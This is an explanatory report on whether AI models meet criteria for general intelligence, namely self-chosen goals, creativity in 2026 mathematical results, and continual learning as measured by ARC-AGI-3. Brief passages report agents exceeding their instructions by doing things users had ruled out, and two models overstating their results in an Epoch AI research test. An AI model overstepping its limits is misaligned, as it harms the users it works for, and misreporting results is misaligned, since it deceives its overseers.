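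The original definitions don't clearly require self-chosen goals either. In Legg and Hutter's definition, which the three critics cite, the environment supplies the reward that the agent pursues, and Gubrud's imagined war machine acted on its commanders' orders. The critics' case is much stronger on evaluation and correction, since METR's researchers found none of the models' test designs useful and the AI shopkeeper fell behind on the rent.

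Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, since they consider their imagined oracle intelligent even though it never acts unprompted. In the passage that Daily Nous discusses, they say that people tend to associate intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, but that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

Will Conner, the reader who found this too hasty, points out that it misses the main objection. Something can be necessary for general intelligence without being part of intelligence, just as people need oxygen to think but oxygen isn't part of thinking. Conner argues that if forming new goals is necessary in this way, language models couldn't be generally intelligent even in principle.

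That conclusion seems too strong, because agents already form new subgoals. An agent that has to fix a bug may find that a program is missing, decide to install it, and then decide to free up disk space first. Freeing up disk space is a subgoal, which the agent adopted without being asked because it helps fix the bug. Conner's requirement is plausible for subgoals, since a system that couldn't form them would get stuck whenever something unexpected happened. It is less clear why a system would also need to choose its final goals. A translator who only works on books that a publisher picks can be as intelligent as one who chooses the books.

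The oracle is also closer to an agent than it seems. If its owner could ask "What should I do next to make this shop profitable?" every few minutes and follow the answers, the shop would do very well. A harness automates roughly this routine. So an oracle that could answer any question would enable its owner to choose means and carry out goals, and the owner would have to supply only the final goal. The same argument counts against today's models, because if their answers were as good as the oracle's, agents running on them wouldn't forget to pay the rent.

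Whether AGI needs goals of its own depends mostly on the definition. Ma and colleagues would require them, since they want a system that generates its own tasks from its values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at work, which probably doesn't require such goals, because most employees do work that someone else chose.

People also disagree about whether models already have goals of their own. Agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions, including by doing things their users had ruled out. One reader at Daily Nous suggested that such cases might be real agency. Another replied that a chatbot can produce text about wanting freedom simply because its training data contained similar writing.

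That reply works better for chatbots than for agents, whose output can delete a file or send an email. But most overreach by agents comes from autonomy in choosing means, combined with poor judgment. A plumber who knocks down a kitchen wall to reach a dripping tap is still pursuing the customer's goal, but in a terrible way. To show that an agent had a goal of its own, researchers would have to find it pursuing the same aim in many unrelated jobs, without being asked, and even when this made it worse at those jobs.

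## Creativity: whether models produce ideas that are new and good

Creativity requires ideas or works that are both new and valuable, and an agent can follow instructions for weeks without producing any of its own. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added that they should also be surprising. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* notes that most patent laws similarly require an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to someone who knows the field.

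Boden divided creativity into three kinds:

- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. People had suitcases and wheels for a very long time before anyone put wheels on a suitcase.
- **Exploring** what a set of rules allows. A chess player who finds a strong new move in an old opening does this without changing the rules of chess.
- **Transforming** the rules, so that new ideas become possible. For some two thousand years, geometers assumed that a point beside a line has exactly one parallel to that line running through it. In the 19th century a few of them dropped this assumption and found consistent new geometries.

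People tend to admire transforming the most, but hardly anyone does it, so Chen and colleagues don't require revolutionary breakthroughs for general intelligence.

### Stricter tests

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues based the Lovelace Test on this remark. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, and its designers can't explain how it did so, even though they know its design and everything they put into it.

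This test was hard for the programs of 2001, whose programmers could usually trace any output back to a rule. It may be too easy for language models, because nobody can trace most of their answers through billions of weights. Even a wrong answer arguably passes, such as GPT-4's claim that 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 is 88. But if "training made this output likely" counts as an explanation, no language model could pass. Either way, the test doesn't measure whether the output is any good.

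David Deutsch, the physicist who calls people "universal explainers", sets a more demanding standard. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that the core of general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that these don't come from extending patterns in past experience. Before 2000, Deutsch had seen thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19, but he expected the years from 2000 on to begin with 20 because he understood how calendars work. A language model would also get this right, but it could rely on explanations of calendars that people had already written. To meet Deutsch's standard, it would need to come up with an explanation that nobody had given it.

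Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested testing for this by training a model only on what people knew in, say, 1911, and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. General relativity is a clear case of transforming, since it replaced a fixed background of space and time with one that matter bends.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only show that the model was weak. A success might come from a few later sentences that slipped into the training data. The testers would also have to avoid giving hints. Einstein wasn't told that gravity needed a new theory of space and time, so asking the model for one would give away much of the answer.

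### Judging the product or the process

"On the Creativity of AI Agents" separates two ways of judging creativity. The "functionalist" way is to judge only whether the result is new, valuable and surprising. The "ontological" way also takes into account how the result came about and what kind of being produced it.

The paper accepts that agents are already creative when judged by results, but only by combining existing ideas and exploring where they lead. It argues that a model can't break out of the human way of thinking about a subject because it chooses each step from probabilities it learned from human writing.

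This argument seems too quick, because a series of predictable words can still express an unprecedented idea. The geometers who dropped the parallel assumption described their new geometries mostly in ordinary mathematical language, and most of their words would have been fairly predictable from the ones before. Developers also train models on whether their answers work, which can reward methods that no person has written down. The paper partly allows for this by making an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from human patterns.

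The paper finds that agents can propose an idea, evaluate it and try again, a process close to how psychologists describe people's creative work. But it also finds that agents have no interest in a task for its own sake, no lasting learning from experience, and no intentions. It connects all three gaps to a lack of consciousness.

The best example for this view is nature, which produces new, beautiful and surprising seashells, although few people consider evolution an artist. This is a reasonable point about who deserves admiration. But most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, so for them the result matters more, just as a company that needs a new drug cares whether the drug works.

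### Experiments with people and models

Experiments on creative tasks mostly judge the result. One of the largest, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026), compared models with 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. A program scores how far apart the words are in meaning, so "cat, thumb, democracy" scores higher than "cat, dog, rabbit". GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model.

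*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals for research on language models written by 49 researchers with proposals on the same topics written by a Claude model. 
The proposals were reviewed by 79 experts who didn't know which were which. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' 4.84. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible.

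In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the model's lead disappeared.

The original study also found that the model repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found a similar loss of variety when 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI help as more novel and more useful, but those stories were also more like each other.

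All these studies used models that are at least two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The results about execution and variety are more interesting because they show problems that a quick rating of a single idea would miss.

### Mathematics

Mathematics gives much stronger evidence about current models. Novelty is easier to establish when a problem has been open for decades, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

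The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. When AI solved several of them around the start of 2026, sceptics replied that it was recombining known methods, often on problems that few people had seriously tried. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture to which the second part of this objection does not apply. Erdős had made the conjecture in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of an Anthropic model also solved it, often by a different method. The Anthropic team already knew that AI could solve the problem, but the different methods are evidence against the idea that the models had found one forgotten proof in their training data.

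#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The October results were more important. One concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about yes-or-no choices. Suppose a party has rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla", each of which mentions up to three people. For n people there are 2^n possible guest lists, and trying every one is the slow way to find out whether any list obeys all the rules. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n steps, which is much faster but still exponential. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

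An internal Claude model found a faster method on 16 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the number of steps in OpenAI's method. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

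n × log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. But this happens so slowly that the new method has no practical use. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would overtake the 1985 method only at around 10^26 variables. The result is valuable because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

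The proof appears to combine existing ideas. Cook quotes a summary of Shiva Kintali's simplified version, which "combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". Sparsification replaces a formula that has a huge number of rules with a collection of formulas that have far fewer. It came from earlier work by the researchers who proposed the hypothesis that the model refuted. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would connect with this kind of problem.

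Other AI proofs from the autumn also fit this description. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as highly nontrivial "compression" followed by diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book".

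#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. One of its main ideas can be explained without most of the mathematics.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The aim is to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions:

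1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to be a repeated one. For example, x² − 6x + 9 is (x − 3)², so it has a double zero at 3.
3. Count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, including repeats. If every solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most ten solutions.

Mathematicians usually detect repeated zeros by differentiating. For example, x² − 6x + 9 has a repeated zero at 3, and its derivative, 2x − 6, is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, which made it very hard to use Stepanov's method on the primes.

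Claude suggested getting the effect of repetition from a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would have the effect of one repeat. For primes up to X, the chain would contain about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

Claude and Alpöge both contributed to the idea. Alpöge had been collecting tools for this problem since he was a student. He had already been working on how to join two ideas in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right comparison for the primes. Claude then did much of the last part of the work by itself.

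In Boden's terms, using theta lifts in a Stepanov-style argument is combining, and making the chain so long is exploring, since it takes a known operation far beyond its usual range. It is less clear that the proof transformed anything. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. But if others use long chains of lifts to solve problems that once seemed out of reach, historians may decide that the proof did change the rules. According to "On the Creativity of AI Agents", transforming will probably be recognisable only from results of this kind, and a standard test for it may be impossible.

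The proof surprised people. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, Zador reports, Tao said that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis and predicted further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. It seems to fit Tao's March comment, because it depends on a new connection.

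*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move against Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. The move was a clear case of exploring, since the rules of Go stayed the same.

#### Whether searching counts as creating

Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to win at chess. Claude's earlier work on the same problem gives the comparison some support. A colleague with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic reports that Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. On the second attempt, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound in the theory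 of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

People also discard many bad ideas, though usually fewer than 650 in a row. The number of attempts can't fully explain the result, because there are far too many possible proofs to try at random. Searching successfully requires generating promising candidates and recognizing which ones are worth pursuing, and those abilities are a large part of what people mean by mathematical creativity. The comparison with Deep Blue is more useful as a warning that a model may not be equally creative in fields where it can't search as widely.

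The sceptics' claim that models recombine existing ideas has therefore held up fairly well, but it doesn't show that models lack creativity. Most good human mathematics also combines and extends existing ideas, so if such work doesn't count as creative, very few mathematicians are creative.

### Inventing a training method

AI models have done much worse at some kinds of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently found a good one, which the models hadn't seen. Both models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

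This is a small version of Hassabis's test, with a training method in place of relativity, and it has the same weakness. Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. These models already knew about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test also covers only one invention, and the two models that took it without knowing that method were not the ones that produced the proofs of October and November.

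The contrast with mathematics is still striking. One likely reason is that checking a proof is quick and gives a definite answer, so a model can try many ideas. An experiment on a training method takes time and money, and its result may be partly due to luck. An inventor who can run only a few experiments has to be good at guessing which ideas will work.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Models seem to be poor at guessing which research ideas are good. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time. In a November rerun (Wang, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), newer models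 did no better, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below chance.

People agreed with the experts much more often than the models did, and the models' choices seem close to random. Disagreeing with the experts isn't always a mistake, since they may agree with each other partly because of fashion as well as good judgement. But if a model can't tell which of two ideas is better, it can produce hundreds of new ones and still need a person to find the good one. In Epoch's study of its own staff's work, models also had trouble picking out the key findings.

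Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, thinks current models lack a "creative spark", though it is hard to know what would count as one. The autumn's proofs are strong evidence that models can produce new mathematical ideas that work. Goertzel may still be right if the spark also includes knowing which ideas are worth having.

That ability includes choosing the question. People posed all of the problems above, some more than a century ago. Einstein and his co-author Leopold Infeld wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". Riemann's contribution in 1859 was noticing a question worth asking. A fair test for models would be to let them pose their own conjectures and see, some years later, whether mathematicians cared about the answers.

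### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians think a proof is valuable mainly because it helps people understand something. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. They thought AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

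The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes four separate checks that finished without an error, so the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone could say why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it doesn't prove 13 hypotheses that the central inequality depends on.

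De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so the AI results aren't proofs. This seems to confuse whether a result has been established with whether it has been explained. Mathematicians have known since 20 November that the Riemann hypothesis is true and can now safely use it in other work, but they don't yet have a good explanation of why it is true. By Deutsch's standard, the most impressive result an AI has helped to produce may therefore still lack its most creative part, which is the explanation.

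People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing." He really understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof of it.

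The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been simplified much faster. Ryan O'Donnell and Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented another by late November. Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to become far simpler too, and a shortened version of the Lean code was ready for checking five days after the announcement.

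## Learning: whether models acquire new skills and keep them

A language model can learn during training, within a session, or in a way that lasts from one session to the next. Suppose a bakery writes orders in its own shorthand, in which "R4/7s" means four rye loaves for seven o'clock, sliced.

A developer could train the model on thousands of these orders, which would change its weights and could let it read the shorthand in every session. But if the bakery later changed "s" to mean "seeded", the model would keep reading it as "sliced" until someone retrained it or told it about the change.

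The baker could instead explain the shorthand in a message, with a few examples. The model would probably read orders correctly for the rest of the session through in-context learning, but the baker would have to explain the shorthand again the next morning.

A new shop assistant does better than either. The baker explains the shorthand once on Monday and mentions on Wednesday that "s" now means seeded. By Friday the assistant reads orders quickly and correctly and still remembers how to work the till. A model that could do this would have continual learning. The four-part definition requires a system to acquire skills from experience and keep them, and learning within a session meets only the first of these requirements.

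### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill at one task with enough data or enough built-in rules. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of the formula is:

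efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has practised. It is 0 if the learner can just repeat what worked in practice, and close to 1 if practice gives almost no help.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the learner starts with.
- Experience is the relevant information that the learner gets while learning.

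The full definition averages this over many tasks. It measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, like Legg and Hutter's K, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Invented numbers still show how it works. Here three learners reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6:

| Learner | Priors | Experience needed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.6 / 30 = 0.02 |
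| B | 10 | 2,000 | 0.6 / 2,010 ≈ 0.0003 |
| C | 2,000 | 10 | 0.6 / 2,010 ≈ 0.0003 |

A final exam would not distinguish A from B, although A is 67 times as efficient. Anyone who watched only the lessons would think C learned fastest, but C had relevant knowledge beforehand, like a Spanish speaker who picks up Portuguese in a month.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry or the persistence of objects. Using only basic ideas is meant to keep test-takers' prior knowledge equal, so that differences in scores come from learning.

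Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, which briefly trains a model's weights on each puzzle it attempts. Models that reason at length before answering then improved quickly. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entries scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026.

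Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles rather than learning on the spot. A computer can generate and check millions of them, and a model that has trained on enough has less to work out during the test. The foundation noticed that a Gemini 3 model, in its reasoning, translated the numbers in a grid into the correct ARC colours, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or give the colour for each number. The model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC data. In Chollet's terms, its priors had grown, so its score was a weaker measure of how efficiently it learned.

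### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. A player might press a key, see a square move, and discover two levels later that touching a certain shape turns the square around. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

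The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two games could be much shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking is free. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions that a fairly good human tester needed by the number that the model needed, then squares the result:

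level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the tester needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much a model can gain from an unexpected shortcut.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is only partly right. Counting actions measures experience within the game well, but it doesn't measure what the player knew beforehand, so Learner C would do very well.

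The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical person.

### From under 1% to 100%

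Scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months. The last column shows runs with an adapter, a harness that uses the memory features provided by the model's developer.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | Not reported |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
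| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Autumn | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The rise was sudden. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gave both of those models less than 0.5%, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model at 30.2% in late July. The autumn figures for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from Faisal. (An earlier report gave Fable 5.2 79%.)

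With its adapter, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. Working out the rules seems to be the hard part, and once a frontier model has done that, it plays efficiently.

Astra also invented its own notation while playing. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. This is much like learning the bakery's shorthand, except that Astra had no teacher. But the harness keeps such notes only until the game ends.

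### What the adapter preserves

Before each move, a model writes private reasoning about what might be happening and what to try. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

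If you were learning an unfamiliar board game and forgot all your thoughts after every turn, apart from a line or two on a notepad, you could see that you had moved the red piece twice but might not know that you had been testing whether it could jump.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, one to keep its reasoning from move to move and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again each turn.

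The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% does the same two things, without changing the weights. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since only Astra had the adapter. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

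People disagree about which of Astra's scores should count. A second commentary on Huxiu argues that 62.7% is closer to the model's own ability, while 99.9% measures a whole system that OpenAI has optimised. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, responding to OpenAI's earlier results with GPT-5.6 Sol, said it uses standard settings to keep comparisons fair.

The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. OpenAI also uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and didn't build them for the games.

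A harness designed for ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence, because its designers may have supplied some of the problem-solving. In the foundation's early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This shows how much a good method can add without changing a model's weights. But the foundation never counts public games as a measure of progress, because they are easier and anyone can study them.

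### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal that a player can reach. Neither condition is guaranteed for someone new to managing an office.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he was pleased to see GPT-6 Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

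The test also doesn't require players to retain what they learn from one game to the next. Most of the games take people only a few minutes, so a player who couldn't form long-term memories might still score 100%. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but according to Faisal it will focus on inventing new ideas, so it may not test lasting memory either.

### Why new learning can erase old learning

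An obvious way to make learning last would be to update a model's weights after every session. The main problem is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on something new damages what the network could already do.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Now someone trains it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, *b* doesn't affect the answer, so training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The network gets the new answer right, but when both inputs are 1, it now answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

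The network could have kept both skills. With *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, it would give both correct answers. Training on the new example didn't lead to these values because it didn't penalize getting the old one wrong.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. The network used the same weights for both skills, and large networks share weights between skills in a similar way.

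Developers can largely avoid this by mixing old examples with the new ones, which also works for the toy network. This is practical for a company that retrains its model every few months, but much less so after each of millions of conversations. A company with one model for all its customers also has to decide whose lessons to accept, since some users will teach the model mistakes, private information or deliberately harmful things.

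In the 2025 paper *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a team at MIT had a model write its own study material about passages of text and then train on it. The model answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

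*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Jessy Lin and colleagues, addressed the forgetting more directly. They gave a model a large bank of memory slots, and training on a new fact changed only the few slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when ordinary training changed all the weights. However, the model was much smaller than today's best ones, and it learned facts rather than a job.

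Some systems from 2026 save their experience and train on it later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents whose software keeps an exact record of what they do, which developers can use to improve the weights. This learning lasts, but it happens in batches, when people decide to run the training.

### Notes instead of changed weights

Most agents that remember anything from one day to the next do it without changing their weights. The harness can keep a very long record in the session, load a file of the model's own notes, or use retrieval, which means searching a store of old documents and pasting in the relevant ones. In the bakery, the model could read a file containing "R is rye, s is seeded" every morning and get the orders right. The baker might not notice any difference from a model that had stored this in its weights.

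Learning from saved records works well within a game. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents learned only from the session and their own files. They tried short series of actions and wrote down confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, which they could still read after the session filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper track with a retrieval method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

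These results support the view that a model's lasting memory doesn't have to be in its weights. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When Otto looks up a museum's address, they argue, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Notes even have some advantages over weights, because people can read, correct and delete them. When the bakery changes the meaning of "s", someone only has to edit one line.

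Hendrycks and colleagues have a point when they object to workarounds like these. A model that keeps notes has to predict what will matter later, so it may leave out a detail that seems trivial but turns out to be important. Retrieval also works only if the model searches at the right time. A customer's complaint in March may explain a strange order in October, but the model will miss the connection if the order doesn't prompt it to search.

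Notes also accumulate. An agent that wrote 1,000 words of notes each working day would have about 250,000 words, or roughly 330,000 tokens, after a year. In three years, the notes would fill a session limited to a million tokens, and the model would have to process all of them every time. Summarizing them saves space but loses detail. OpenAI says a large amount of text can slightly impair a model's performance even before the session is full.

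Notes are probably a good substitute for remembering facts and explicit rules, but there is less evidence that they can replace practice. Someone with an excellent French grammar book still speaks French slowly. Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI shows that a model can have examples of a style without mastering it. A human designer would usually pick up the style after a few weeks of corrections, without being able to write down everything that had changed.

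### How much a learner should have to read

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how much data and computing power models need. He says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have "read far less than us", yet would learn and reason much better.

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a large model may train on ten trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much language. Children also learn by looking, and Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so visual data can't fully explain why children need so much less language.

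Models also use a lot of computing power. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Bach's standard is too strict as a requirement for AGI, because no person could meet it. It requires a system to be more compact than people and to have read less than they have. A weaker version, such as ARC Prize's, is more plausible. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

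One common reply is that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, resembles evolution more than childhood. Babies are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, it is fairer to compare what a trained model learns in a session with what a person learns in life. Astra does very well on that comparison, at least in ARC-AGI-3's games, where it needed less experience than the human testers.

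The analogy is only partly right. Evolution passes on its results through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up about two million megabytes. No genome contains French or the date of the Battle of Hastings, which people have to learn during their lives and models learn in pre-training. So pre-training does the work of both evolution and school. Chollet's formula wouldn't let a model off either, because counting pre-training as priors instead of experience leaves their sum the same. (It would also count what evolution has given people.)

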